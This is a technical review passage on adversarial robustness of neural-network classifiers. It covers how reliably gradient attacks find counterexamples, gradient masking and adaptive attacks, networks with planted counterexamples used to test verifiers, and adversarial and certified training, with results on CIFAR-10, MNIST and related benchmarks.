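For a property that holds, the attack only adds to the running time. On one SafeNLP problem with a counterexample, SuperSimple finished in 0.12 seconds. On another, where the property holds, it took 3.59 seconds because the attack had to fail before it computed bounds. α,β-CROWN proved that property in 0.16 seconds but took 0.66 seconds to find the counterexample in the first problem. On this set, it probably tries quick bounds before the attack, which is the better order when many properties are easy to prove.

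A failed attack does not make a proof any easier, so a stronger attack could have prevented the timeouts in Kaulen's measurements only where the property is false.

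## What a failed attack shows

A counterexample proves that a network is not robust at an input, but a failed attack leaves open whether a counterexample exists. *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) calls it a common mistake to conclude that a network is robust because an attack found nothing.

A failed attack is weaker evidence that no counterexample exists if the attack often misses counterexamples that do. Researchers have measured this miss rate on problems where a complete verifier had computed the right answer or where they had planted counterexamples themselves. Good attacks miss few counterexamples on small, ordinary networks, but they have missed most of them on networks with misleading gradients.

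### A failure with no gradient leading to it

Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the margin

m(x) = 1 − 20 · ReLU(x − 0.9)

The margin is 1 for every x up to 0.9. It then falls to 0 at x = 0.95 and −1 at x = 1, so every x from 0.95 to 1 is a counterexample. PGD started at x = 0 computes a gradient of zero, so it stays there however many steps it runs.

Random restarts help. If a restart lands above 0.9, where the gradient is −20, the attack soon reaches a counterexample. That stretch is 0.1 long in a range of length 2, so each restart has a 5% chance of landing there, and the probability that 100 restarts all miss it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

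The odds get much worse with more inputs. Suppose the margin drops only when d inputs all exceed 0.9. This takes only a few extra ReLUs to replace x with the smallest of the d inputs, since min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b). The chance per restart is then 0.05 to the power d, which is 1 in 400 for two inputs, 1 in 3.2 million for five and about 1 in 10¹³ for ten.

A hundred failed restarts are good evidence that few starting points lead the attack to a counterexample, but they are not evidence that no counterexample exists. If each restart had more than a 3% chance of success, 100 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

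Other methods do better on this example. A search that tries only the extreme values −1 and 1 finds the counterexample half the time with one input, and once in 1,024 tries with ten inputs. A verifier's linear bound on the one-input margin is −x, which is lowest at x = 1. Running the network at that point gives the counterexample.

### How close attacks come on small networks

The best evidence that trained networks rarely behave like this comes from Marro and Lombardi. They used about 2,250 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and nine small networks per data set (three architectures, each with ordinary training and two kinds of adversarial training). For each image, they ran six attacks, including FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, plus random noise, and kept the closest counterexample. They then used the complete verifier MIPVerify to compute the true distance to the nearest counterexample.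 They published all the counterexamples as a data set called UG100.

The pool overestimated the true distance by an average of 4.09% on MNIST and 2.21% on CIFAR-10. With faster settings the figures were 4.65% and 2.04%, so the extra computation made little difference. The error was smaller than 1/255, one brightness level, for more than 98% of the CIFAR-10 images but only about 80% of the MNIST images.

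An error of this size matters only near the edge of the box. If an attack overestimates every distance by 4%, then at ε = 0.1 it fails only on images whose nearest counterexample is between about 0.096 and 0.1 away.

The errors were also predictable. A linear formula that estimates the true distance from the attack's distance explained about 99% or more of the variation. Marro and Lombardi suggest that a running system attack each new input and, if the attack succeeds within ε, pass the input to a person or a slower model. An adversarial example made from an ordinary image would set off this check, because the original image is a nearby input with a different class. The check catches every adversarial example within ε if the attack is exact, but an ordinary attack can miss some.

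The whole study took about 45,000 core-hours, including test runs and the slower attacks. The fast attack pool took about 8 hours on one desktop computer with a six-core processor and a modest graphics card.

There are good reasons not to extend these results to deployed networks. The networks tested had only about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, and even those with ordinary training classified only 48% to 56% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly. Marro and Lombardi also excluded the cases where MIPVerify had not determined the exact distance, an average of 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10. Attacks may well do worst in those cases too, and if so, the averages overstate how well attacks perform.

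In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, the paper that introduced MIPVerify, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) report weaker results for PGD used alone. They tested MNIST networks trained for several radii with a method that makes robustness easier to prove, and determined for every test image whether a counterexample existed. Among images that the network classified correctly but that had a counterexample in the box, PGD found one for 89% at ε = 0.1, 82% at ε = 0.2, 79% at ε = 0.3 and 57% at ε = 0.4.

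PGD was far more likely to miss when the nearest counterexample was almost ε away, which fits the UG100 results. A pool of attacks would probably have found more counterexamples, but many developers would try PGD first, and at the largest radius it missed more than 40% of the vulnerable images.

### Planted counterexamples

Neither of these studies used networks designed to defeat attacks. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to contain counterexamples that attacks cannot find. They did this to test verifiers, because a verifier that reports a proof for such a network must have a bug.

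They built each network as follows:

1. Generate random inputs with random labels. For ten of these inputs, pick a random point close to the edge of the box and assign it the wrong class.
2. Train the network to give that point the wrong class, but aim for a lead of only 0.01. A larger lead made the counterexample easier to find.
3. At the same time, train the network on whatever PGD finds in the rest of the box, including its results from the last 300 rounds of training.
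4. Attack the finished network with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 PGD steps each, and with AutoAttack. Keep only the planted counterexamples that survive.

An attack of up to five million gradient steps failed to find 206 of 260 counterexamples planted in 26 networks. Zhou and colleagues examined two of the networks more closely. Moving a planted counterexample by 0.0003 in one network, or 0.0007 in the other, was typically enough to make the network classify it correctly, although the boxes had radii of 0.5 and 0.2, respectively.

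The test exposed bugs in three well-known verifiers. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both reported false proofs for networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of values with its mean. Both used a library that treated the windows as non-overlapping without warning, a bug the library's developers have since fixed. The 2023 version of the third verifier, Marabou, reported false proofs for 29 of the 30 planted counterexamples in three other networks. Its developers suspected a fault in how it worked with an outside solver, but the exact cause remains unknown.

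At the 2023 verification contest, Marabou claimed proofs for every problem in a set of vision transformers, and no other tool produced a counterexample. The organisers later found these claims unsound, which is a reason for caution about ACT's 200 unconfirmed transformer proofs in 2026.

Zhou and colleagues' networks are artificial, with at most 75 inputs, and they classify random numbers. A very strong attack can fail on them even though they are not robust, but we cannot infer from them how often ordinary training produces such networks. They matter more to a buyer who does not trust the supplier, because anyone who trains a network can hide a failure in it. α,β-CROWN's lead over plain PGD on this set in the 2026 contest suggests that complete verification can help here.

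### When a missed worst case changes a decision

An attack that comes close to the worst case may be good enough for some decisions. In *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024) tested this on the choice between control policies, networks that decide what a system does next. The policies balance a pole on a moving cart (Cartpole), drive a car out of a valley (Mountain Car), or set the rate at which a computer sends data over the internet (Aurora).

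For each task, Amir and colleagues selected 16 policies that had all done well in training. Some of them failed in unfamiliar conditions, and the researchers wanted to remove these in advance. They assumed that good policies make similar decisions while each bad policy fails in its own way. For each of the 120 pairs of policies, they used Marabou to compute the largest disagreement anywhere in the unfamiliar range of inputs. They then discarded the policies that disagreed most with the rest. All the remaining policies performed well.

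Next they replaced the verifier with gradient attacks that search for the largest disagreement:

| Task | Inputs | Attack | Pairs with the verifier's answer | Pairs with too low an answer | Pairs with no usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 30 | FGSM | 70 | 50 | 0 |
| Aurora | 30 | PGD | 104 | 16 | 0 |
| Cartpole | 4 | PGD with output conditions | 56 | 61 | 3 |
| Mountain Car | 2 | PGD with output conditions | 38 | 35 | 47 |

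PGD matched the verifier on 87% of the Aurora pairs, but one of the three rules for discarding policies then let a bad policy through. On Cartpole and Mountain Car, all three rules let a bad policy through.

A better attack might have closed much of this gap. As described, PGD starts from the middle of the input range and makes no random restarts, so it has the same weakness as PGD started at x = 0 in the one-input example. For Cartpole and Mountain Car, it also had to satisfy conditions on the policies' outputs, which PGD is not designed to do. But the networks were small enough that there was little reason to rely on an attack instead of a verifier. Marabou answered each Mountain Car query within an hour and each Cartpole query within 12 hours. Of the 24,000 Aurora queries, only 12 took longer than 12 hours.

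### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

In the examples so far, attacks failed because counterexamples were rare or hard to reach. An attack can also fail when counterexamples are plentiful but the gradient does not lead to them, which is called gradient masking. For example, multiplying the toy network's scores by 1,000 masks its cross-entropy gradient, because the gradient then rounds to zero. Masking also occurs when a network adds random noise to its input, which changes the gradient from run to run, or includes a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding pixel values.

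Many methods that were supposed to make networks robust, known as defences, turned out to mask gradients instead. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recent defences and found masked gradients in seven. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They used two techniques that are now standard:

- If the network is random, the attack averages the gradient over many runs. This is called expectation over transformation.
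- If one step has no useful gradient, the attack runs that step as usual in the forward pass but replaces it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass.

An adaptive attack is one designed around the workings of a particular defence. By 2020 most researchers who proposed a defence knew that they should try one, but Tramèr and colleagues still broke 13 published defences that year. Many of the original tests had included an adaptive attack that was too weak.

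#### An audit of one defence

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) shows how to build an adaptive attack. The defence makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, predicts the class at several layers of the network, and combines the predictions with a rule called CrossMax. For each class, CrossMax rescales the scores from the layers and keeps only the third-highest, so most layers contribute little or nothing to the gradient.

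The defence had kept high accuracy under AutoAttack, and its gradients looked meaningful to people. Changing an image until the network classified it as a cat produced cat-like shapes. Researchers had seen this in robust networks and took it as a sign that gradient masking was not a problem.

Zhang and colleagues attacked the defence on 100 test images from each data set, at ε = 8/255, adding one improvement at a time:

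| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed on a copy that averages instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random runs | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more averaging and a margin-based loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

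The largest single improvement to the attack on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax, attacking the simplified network, and testing the resulting adversarial examples on the original network. AutoAttack had lowered accuracy by 27 points, only about a third of the final attack's reduction of almost 78 points.

This audit used only techniques that were already known. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current tests are weak mainly because of their method, and that running an off-the-shelf tool such as AutoAttack is not enough to test a new defence.

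The first version of their own audit had the opposite error. It ran several attacks in a row and measured the allowed change from the result of the previous attack instead of from the original image, so after ten attacks a pixel could have moved by ten times the limit. The designer of the defence found the bug. The corrected audit saves each adversarial example to disk, and a separate program checks it against the original image and the original network.

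#### Recent cases

Gradient masking can also occur in networks that have no defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) examines networks that read marks on voting ballots. After ordinary training, some of them were so confident that their two class probabilities came out as exactly 1 and 0, and the gradient the attack needed was zero. A modified version of the DLR loss restored a usable gradient. The original version would not have worked because it divides by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores, and these networks have only two classes.

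*Keep It Real* (2025) tests defences that compress and decompress an image before classifying it, to try to remove the adversarial change. One compressor, Hyperprior, held up well against attacks that used its own gradients, but its accuracy collapsed under black-box attacks and under attacks that used gradients from a substitute for the compressor. Two other versions, designed to produce realistic images, lost only a little accuracy under the same adaptive attacks. They are therefore more promising, though a better attack may still break them.

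*Auto-ART*, a review from April 2026, adds two more cases. In TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, certain settings cause masking and make the network look more robust than it is. In defences that clean an image with a diffusion model (an image-generating network), the usual software computed incorrect gradients through the model, so tests that used those gradients were unreliable. *Auto-ART* concludes that no single procedure can yet detect masking in every kind of system.

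Detectors also need adaptive tests. A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to reject adversarial inputs. An attack aimed only at the classifier isn't designed to evade the detector, so testing with it overestimates how well the detector works. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, trained a second network as a detector and attacked both networks together. Of the CIFAR-10 adversarial examples that fooled the classifier at ε = 8/255, about 57% also got past the detector. The result was nearly the same for PGD, which they had used in training, as for two attacks they had not used. The detector also rejected 5.6% of unaltered images.

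When the limit applied to the total (Euclidean) size of the change instead of the change per pixel, the attack succeeded 96% of the time. This is partly because the new limit was looser, allowing a total size of 3.0, while the per-pixel limit allows at most 1.74.

#### Warning signs

Some results are impossible, or at least suspicious, if an attack is working properly:

- **A black-box attack beats a white-box attack.** Hyperprior failed this check.
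- **Accuracy rises with the radius.** True robust accuracy can never rise as ε grows. *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports that APGD's results on one network did not change steadily in one direction as ε increased.
- **Accuracy stays high at a huge radius.** At ε = 0.5, every box contains the same uniformly mid-grey image. The network can assign it to only one class, so true robust accuracy cannot exceed the share of the most common class.
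- **The attack misses known counterexamples.** In a test devised by Zimmermann and colleagues, the tester retrains the last layer of the network so that every image has a counterexample nearby, then runs the original attack. For the defence that Zhang and colleagues audited, the original attack passed this test only 60% of the time.

Passing these checks doesn't prove that an attack is strong. The planted counterexamples in SoundnessBench probably wouldn't trigger most of the checks, since the gradients elsewhere in the box can be normal.

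### The gap between attacks and proofs

Running both an attack and a verifier on the same network gives an upper bound on how many vulnerable inputs the attack missed. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) provides figures for networks trained to make proofs easier, with AutoAttack as the attack and α,β-CROWN as the verifier. The last column compares the number of vulnerable images AutoAttack found with the maximum number the proofs allow.

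| Data set and ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy | Gap in points | Vulnerable images found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% | 0.02 | At least 97% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% | 0.66 | At least 86% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.31 | At least 77% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.85 | At least 95% |
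| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% | 2.95 | At least 75% |

For these networks, a failed run of AutoAttack is strong evidence of robustness. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, for example, AutoAttack found no adversarial example for 36.69% of the images, and α,β-CROWN proved nearly all of them robust. AutoAttack may have found a larger share of the vulnerable images than the table shows, because some of the undecided images are probably robust.

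The gap between accuracy under attack and verified accuracy depends heavily on how the network was trained. In a comparison under identical conditions on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the gap was 3.2 points for the training method that Melis and colleagues propose and 10.2 points for a rival method, CC-DIST. The CC-DIST network had higher accuracy under AutoAttack (69.97% against 68.38%) but lower verified accuracy (59.80% against 65.20%), so either network could be the more robust one.

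The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy is far larger with adversarial training alone. Melis and colleagues also trained networks of the same architecture on adversarial examples, without any term to make proofs easier. The one for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 kept 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, four points more than the network in the table. They estimated its certified accuracy at about zero, because α,β-CROWN could not verify any of the ten images they tried within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images is a small sample, and this result would not be surprising even if 20% of the images were provable, but the gap is probably still at least 45 points.

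#### Weak attacks or loose bounds

Part of the gap comes from counterexamples that the attack missed, and the rest from robust images that the verifier did not prove robust. Melis and colleagues do not separate the two, but Tjeng and colleagues' exact results separate them for five small MNIST networks. The table compares PGD with the best proofs available before Tjeng and colleagues' work, which came from incomplete verifiers. The true robust accuracy in the third column divides the gap into its two parts.

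| Training and ε | Accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy | Earlier certified accuracy | Points due to missed counterexamples | Points due to loose bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% | 0.27 | 1.44 |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% | 84.59% | 0.71 | 5.67 |
| Certified, 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82.50% | 1.14 | 6.82 |
| Certified, 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 64.97% | 3.09 | 9.24 |
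| Certified, 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% | 9.76 | 13.51 |

Loose bounds account for most of the gap in every row, from 58% at ε = 0.4 to 89% for the network with adversarial training. A separate comparison of distances also found that verifiers were less accurate than attacks. On small MNIST networks, the best incomplete verifiers could prove robustness only within less than half the distance to the nearest counterexample. The distances found by the attacks in UG100 were off by 2% to 5%.

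Attacks and verifiers have both improved since 2017, so these proportions may not hold for the 2026 figures. AutoAttack is stronger than plain PGD, and α,β-CROWN can keep splitting a problem when its first bounds are too loose.

Tjeng and colleagues also found why adversarial training makes proofs so slow. They compared two networks with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs each. In the network with certified training, an average of 121 ReLUs could switch inside the box, and verification took 3.5 seconds per image. In the one with adversarial training, 546 could switch, and verification took 136 seconds. The verifier still left 3% of the test images undecided, and it found counterexamples that PGD had missed for only 0.11% of them.

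The large gap that Melis and colleagues report for adversarial training therefore probably comes mostly from the verifier, though their data are not enough to confirm this. A network of that size could also have many counterexamples that AutoAttack misses, and the verifier has so far been too slow to check.

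## Why adversarial training uses white-box attacks

A tester usually attacks each test image once. In adversarial training, the developer attacks every training image on every pass through the training set, often for a hundred passes or more, because each update to the weights can create new counterexamples. Attacks that don't use gradients are usually far too slow for this.

### The min-max objective

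Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images as low as possible. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss at each image with the highest loss anywhere in the box around it:

minimise, over the weights θ, the average over all training images of (maximum of L(θ, x′, y) over all x′ in the box around x)

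The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the developer solves the outer minimization. If the maximum loss at an image is below log 2 (about 0.69), the network gives the correct class more than half of the probability everywhere in the box, so it is locally robust at that image.

Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network during training, so the developer approximates it with an attack. One round of training goes like this:

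1. Take a small batch of training images, for example 128.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each image from a random point in its box.
3. Compute the loss at the points PGD found, using the original labels.
4. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights, and change the weights slightly to lower it.
5. Discard the adversarial examples, which may no longer fool the changed network, and take the next batch.

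For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of 2/255 with ε = 8/255. They saw no benefit in restarting PGD several times per batch, since each image gets a new random start each time it comes up.

### Why the worst input gives the right update

Danskin's theorem, from 1967, implies that if the loss is smooth and has a single worst input, the gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary gradient at that input. The update therefore does not have to account for the fact that changing the weights can move the worst input.

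For example, a linear classifier with the margin 2x1 − x2 has a margin of 0.7 at (0.6, 0.5). If each coordinate can change by up to ε = 0.2, the worst input is (0.4, 0.7), where the margin is 0.1. If training raises the first weight from 2 to 2.1, the lowest margin in this box rises by 0.04 to 0.14. The gradient with respect to that weight at the worst input correctly predicts this rise, 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, while the gradient at the original input predicts 0.06.

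Real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions. ReLUs make the loss non-smooth, though Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land on a kink. Ties between several inputs for the highest loss are a more serious problem. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) gave a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* in which a descent step using the gradient at one of the tied inputs raises the worst-case loss, however small the step.

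This can happen even in a network with just two weights, u and v. Suppose inputs A and B tie for the highest loss. Raising u by 0.01 raises the loss at A by 0.02 but lowers it at B by 0.01. Raising v by 0.01 raises both losses by 0.01. A step based on the gradient at A lowers both weights, u by twice as much as v. Lowering u by 0.02 and v by 0.01 reduces the loss at A by 0.05 but increases it at B by 0.01, so the highest loss rises. Lowering v alone would have reduced the loss at both inputs.

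Latorre and his co-authors propose an update that avoids this problem. They concede that ordinary PGD training still works better for networks that combine ReLUs with batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales values within each batch, and that current theory cannot explain why.

#### What an approximate attack loses

PGD may also miss the worst input and find a loss below the true maximum. Training can then reduce the loss PGD finds without reducing the maximum. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply in this case, though the method tends to work in practice. According to *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), an attack that falls well short of the maximum can produce a misleading update.

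Mądry and colleagues offer two reasons for optimism. First, an update at any real counterexample still lowers the loss there. Second, when they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points in the box around a test image, the final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. However, they tested only a few images this way, and random restarts can't rule out an isolated counterexample like those planted in SoundnessBench.

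Training with a weak attack can give much worse results. The next table shows the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 architecture after three kinds of training, with ε = 8/255.

| Training | Unaltered images | Under FGSM | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On 7-step PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM examples classifies them more accurately than unaltered images, but it misclassifies every PGD example. It has adapted to the narrow set of changes that FGSM produces. When ε is small, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar examples, in which case FGSM is a reasonable attack to train on.

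### Why the attack has to be cheap

An ordinary update takes one forward and one backward pass per image. Each PGD step adds another forward and backward pass, so training with ten steps takes about 11 times as much computation as ordinary training.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If the network trains on each one 100 times, the developer has to run five million attacks. The table compares the computation required for four ways of doing this.

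| Method | Work for five million attacks |
|---|---|
| PGD with 10 steps | 50 million steps, or 100 million passes |
| Black-box attack with 5,000 queries | 25 billion queries |
| PGD with 10 steps, gradients from finite differences | About 154 billion queries |
| Complete verifier that takes one second per image | 58 days |

The black-box attack needs 250 times as many passes as PGD, so a training run that takes two hours with PGD would take almost three weeks. The developer could allow fewer queries, but would then be training on weaker examples. A complete verifier could find the exact worst input, but assuming it takes one second per image is very optimistic for networks on which many proofs take longer than 1,000 seconds.

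The developer already has the weights, so there is no reason to do without the gradient.

### Adversarial examples from other networks

The main alternative is to take adversarial examples from other networks. Tramèr, Kurakin and Papernot (2017) proposed this in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* after studying why single-step training fails. They found that such training makes the loss curve sharply near each training image, so the gradient there no longer shows where the loss is high. The single-step attack then produces weak examples, and the network never learns to resist strong ones.

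A network in training cannot weaken an attack in this way if the attack's gradients come from a different network. Ensemble adversarial training therefore adds adversarial examples computed on other trained networks. If those networks stay fixed, the developer can compute the examples once and reuse them, which avoids most of the computation for the inner attack.

On ImageNet, training with adversarial examples borrowed from other networks made networks strongly robust to black-box attacks, and one of them won the first round of a 2017 competition between defences. But the borrowed examples exploit the weaknesses of those other networks, so they may not be the worst inputs for the network being trained. Mądry and colleagues report that PGD, a white-box attack, reliably finds counterexamples for networks trained this way.

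PGD training also protects against transfer attacks. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network with adversarial examples generated on an ordinary network, its accuracy fell only from 87.3% to 86.0%. Examples from a separately PGD-trained copy lowered it to 64.2%, and a white-box attack with the same number of steps lowered it to 50.0%. Ensemble training may be enough for a developer who worries only about attackers who don't have the weights, but it is a poor choice for one who wants local robustness.

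### Single-step training and catastrophic overfitting

Training on FGSM examples takes only about twice as much computation as ordinary training, so researchers have spent years trying to make it reliable. The obstacle is catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks partway through training.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded this on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. In one epoch, or one pass through the training images, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%. The network still resisted the FGSM attack used in training, so the training loss did not reveal the drop. In three runs, the collapse occurred between epochs 19 and 21 of 100.

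Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two saved versions, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The training attack's direction was close to PGD's before the drop and unrelated to it afterwards.

Moving the weights in a straight line from a robust version of the network to one whose robustness had collapsed changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed about 70% or more of the robustness. The loss is almost flat along this line, so training does almost nothing to move the weights back.

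The collapse ends in gradient masking, which can mislead a developer who tests the network with a weak attack. Under three-step PGD, the collapsed network's accuracy appeared to rise to 86%.

#### Resetting the weights

A running average of the weights changes more slowly than the weights themselves. In Pan's experiment, the averaged network's accuracy under PGD stayed between 44% and 46% throughout the collapse. Pan therefore developed a training method that checks the network with ten-step PGD after each epoch. If accuracy on held-out images falls more than eight points below its best value, the method resets the weights to their average.

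Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets. None of the four runs with resets collapsed, and their average accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%. The timing of the reset also mattered. In one run, a threshold of eight points led to a final accuracy of 50.61%. A threshold of ten points triggered the reset one epoch later, when the average was already damaged, and the final accuracy was 7.94%.

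Four successful runs are weak evidence that the problem is solved, since Pan calculates that they are consistent with a failure rate of up to 53%. The reset also does not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too. One run without the safeguard lost its robustness on the test images while its PGD accuracy on the held-out images stayed high, so even a check after every epoch can miss a collapse.

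#### What single-step training saves

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty training methods on the same networks, with the same training schedule and no extra data. The table gives the results for five of them on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% | 1,996 s |
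| FGSM with a random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 1,902 s |
| NuAT (single-step) | 80.98% | 50.10% | 2,937 s |
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% | 6,954 s |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.36% | 50.49% | 7,027 s |

Plain FGSM training still scores 37% because Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that did best against PGD on held-out images, and that version can come from before a collapse. NuAT, which penalises differences between the network's outputs on unaltered and attacked images, came within 0.4 points of the best PGD result and took 42% as long.

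Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or beat PGD training. The comparison with plain PGD is not quite fair, because the single-step methods use averaged weights, which account for about six points of the difference between the two PGD rows. The best single-step methods are about as robust as PGD with averaged weights, and their main advantage is speed.

This advantage does not reliably hold on other data. On CIFAR-100, NuAT reached only 14.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 26.90% for PGD with averaged weights. LIET, another single-step method, reached 26.64% on CIFAR-100 and did slightly better than PGD on TinyImageNet. A developer with a new data set can't tell in advance which single-step method will work, and trying several of them uses up the time they save.

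Starting from a pretrained network may make single-step training more stable. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025), FGSM training from scratch on object photographs ended with almost no robustness to PGD at ε = 8/255, but FGSM remained stable at the same radius when it adjusted only a small part of a pretrained vision transformer. The two experiments used different architectures, so the pretrained weights may not be the only reason for the difference.

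### How robust the best networks are

The 2026 tests by Al-Najjar and Jelasity include several of the most robust published networks. The table shows four networks that a 2023 project trained using images from a diffusion model. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers. The last column gives each network's lowest accuracy under the attacks the two researchers tried, all at ε = 8/255.

| Data set | Clean accuracy | Lowest accuracy under attack |
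|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.26% | 70.65% |
| SVHN | 95.56% | 63.98% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22% | 42.67% |
| TinyImageNet | 65.19% | 31.28% |

In 2017, the CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues was 87.3% accurate on clean images and 45.8% accurate under 20-step PGD. The improvement since then is even larger than the difference in accuracy, because the 2026 attacks are stronger. Still, for about 29% of the CIFAR-10 test images, the best network in the table either misclassifies the original image or has a known counterexample. For TinyImageNet, the share is almost 69%.

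#### The loss of clean accuracy

Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was about eight percentage points less accurate on clean images than the same architecture with ordinary training. For their MNIST network, the drop was 0.4 points. The 2023 CIFAR-10 network is less than two points below their ordinarily trained network from 2017, so the drop can be reduced, but this takes a bigger network and more data.

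The choice of training method affects how much clean accuracy the developer gives up. In Pan and Yao's tests on CIFAR-100, a method called LIET was about eight points more accurate than another, SSAT, under AutoAttack (26.64% against 18.83%), but about 16 points less accurate on clean images (50.47% against 66.79%).

#### The cost in network size and data

Robust training needs larger networks than ordinary training, because a boundary that separates whole boxes of perturbed images can be much more complicated than one that separates single points. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD training on very small networks, the networks put every image in the same class, although ordinary training of the same networks gave useful classifiers.

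Adversarial training also benefits from more data. Pan and Yao report that leading entries on RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust networks, increasingly rely on hundreds of millions of generated images. They warn that these may include images similar to those in the test set, which would make the networks look more robust than they are. Their best result without additional data, on a small network, was 50.49%, about 20 points below the CIFAR-10 network in the table. The two differ in network size, training schedule and data, so the comparison can't show how much each contributes.

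### Why finding robust weights may be harder than attacking

Marro and Lombardi proved that, in the worst case, finding robust weights is probably harder than finding a counterexample. An attacker needs to find one input that changes the class, while a developer needs to find weights that keep the class the same for every input in the box. Having to cover every input puts the developer's problem in a higher complexity class, called Σ₂ᴾ.

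Marro and Lombardi's Theorem 3.7 states that finding robust weights for a ReLU network is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, even for a single input. The class Σ₂ᴾ contains the problems that a computer could solve in nondeterministic polynomial (NP) time if it also had a device that answered any NP question in one step. For robust training, the device would be a perfect and instant attack. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in Σ₂ᴾ are harder than every problem in NP. If so, a developer with a perfect attack could still have no fast way to find robust weights in every case.

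The theorem must include a condition on which weights the developer may use. Otherwise, the developer could set all the weights to zero, and the network would be perfectly robust because it would give every input the same class. Marro and Lombardi allow any condition that a computer can check quickly, and they build a logic puzzle into both the network and the condition.

They see the result as a possible explanation for why researchers so often break new defences. The result fits that history, but there could be simpler causes, such as weak tests. The theorem also establishes nothing about typical networks, and PGD training achieves a good deal of robustness in practice.

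Attacking becomes harder than defending when the defence attacks each new input at run time and rejects the input if the attack succeeds. Running this defence with an exact attack is NP-hard. No adversarial example within ε of an accepted image can get past it, and finding one slightly further away that does is Σ₂ᴾ-hard. But exact attacks are too slow for large networks, and the defence loses its guarantee with an ordinary attack.

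### Certified training

Adversarial training makes attacks fail, but it leaves many ReLUs that can switch between active and inactive within the box of allowed inputs, which slows proofs of robustness. Certified training addresses this by including computed bounds in the training loss.

The simplest version replaces the attack with interval bounds. For the toy network at ε = 0.2, the interval bound on the margin is −0.3, although the true minimum is 0.1. Training on the bound therefore penalises the network for a failure that does not exist. It also pushes the network towards weights that make the interval bounds tight, and networks with such weights are often less accurate.

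Newer methods combine the bound with an attack. Two of the best known are MTL-IBP and SABR.

**MTL-IBP** computes one loss at the point an attack finds and another from the interval bound, then takes a weighted average. In the toy network at ε = 0.2, FGSM reaches a margin of 0.1, which gives a loss of 0.644. The interval bound of −0.3 gives 0.854. If the bound has a weight of 0.25, the training loss is

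0.75 × 0.644 + 0.25 × 0.854 ≈ 0.697

A weight of 0 gives adversarial training, and a weight of 1 gives pure interval training. The developer chooses a value in between to balance accuracy against ease of proof.

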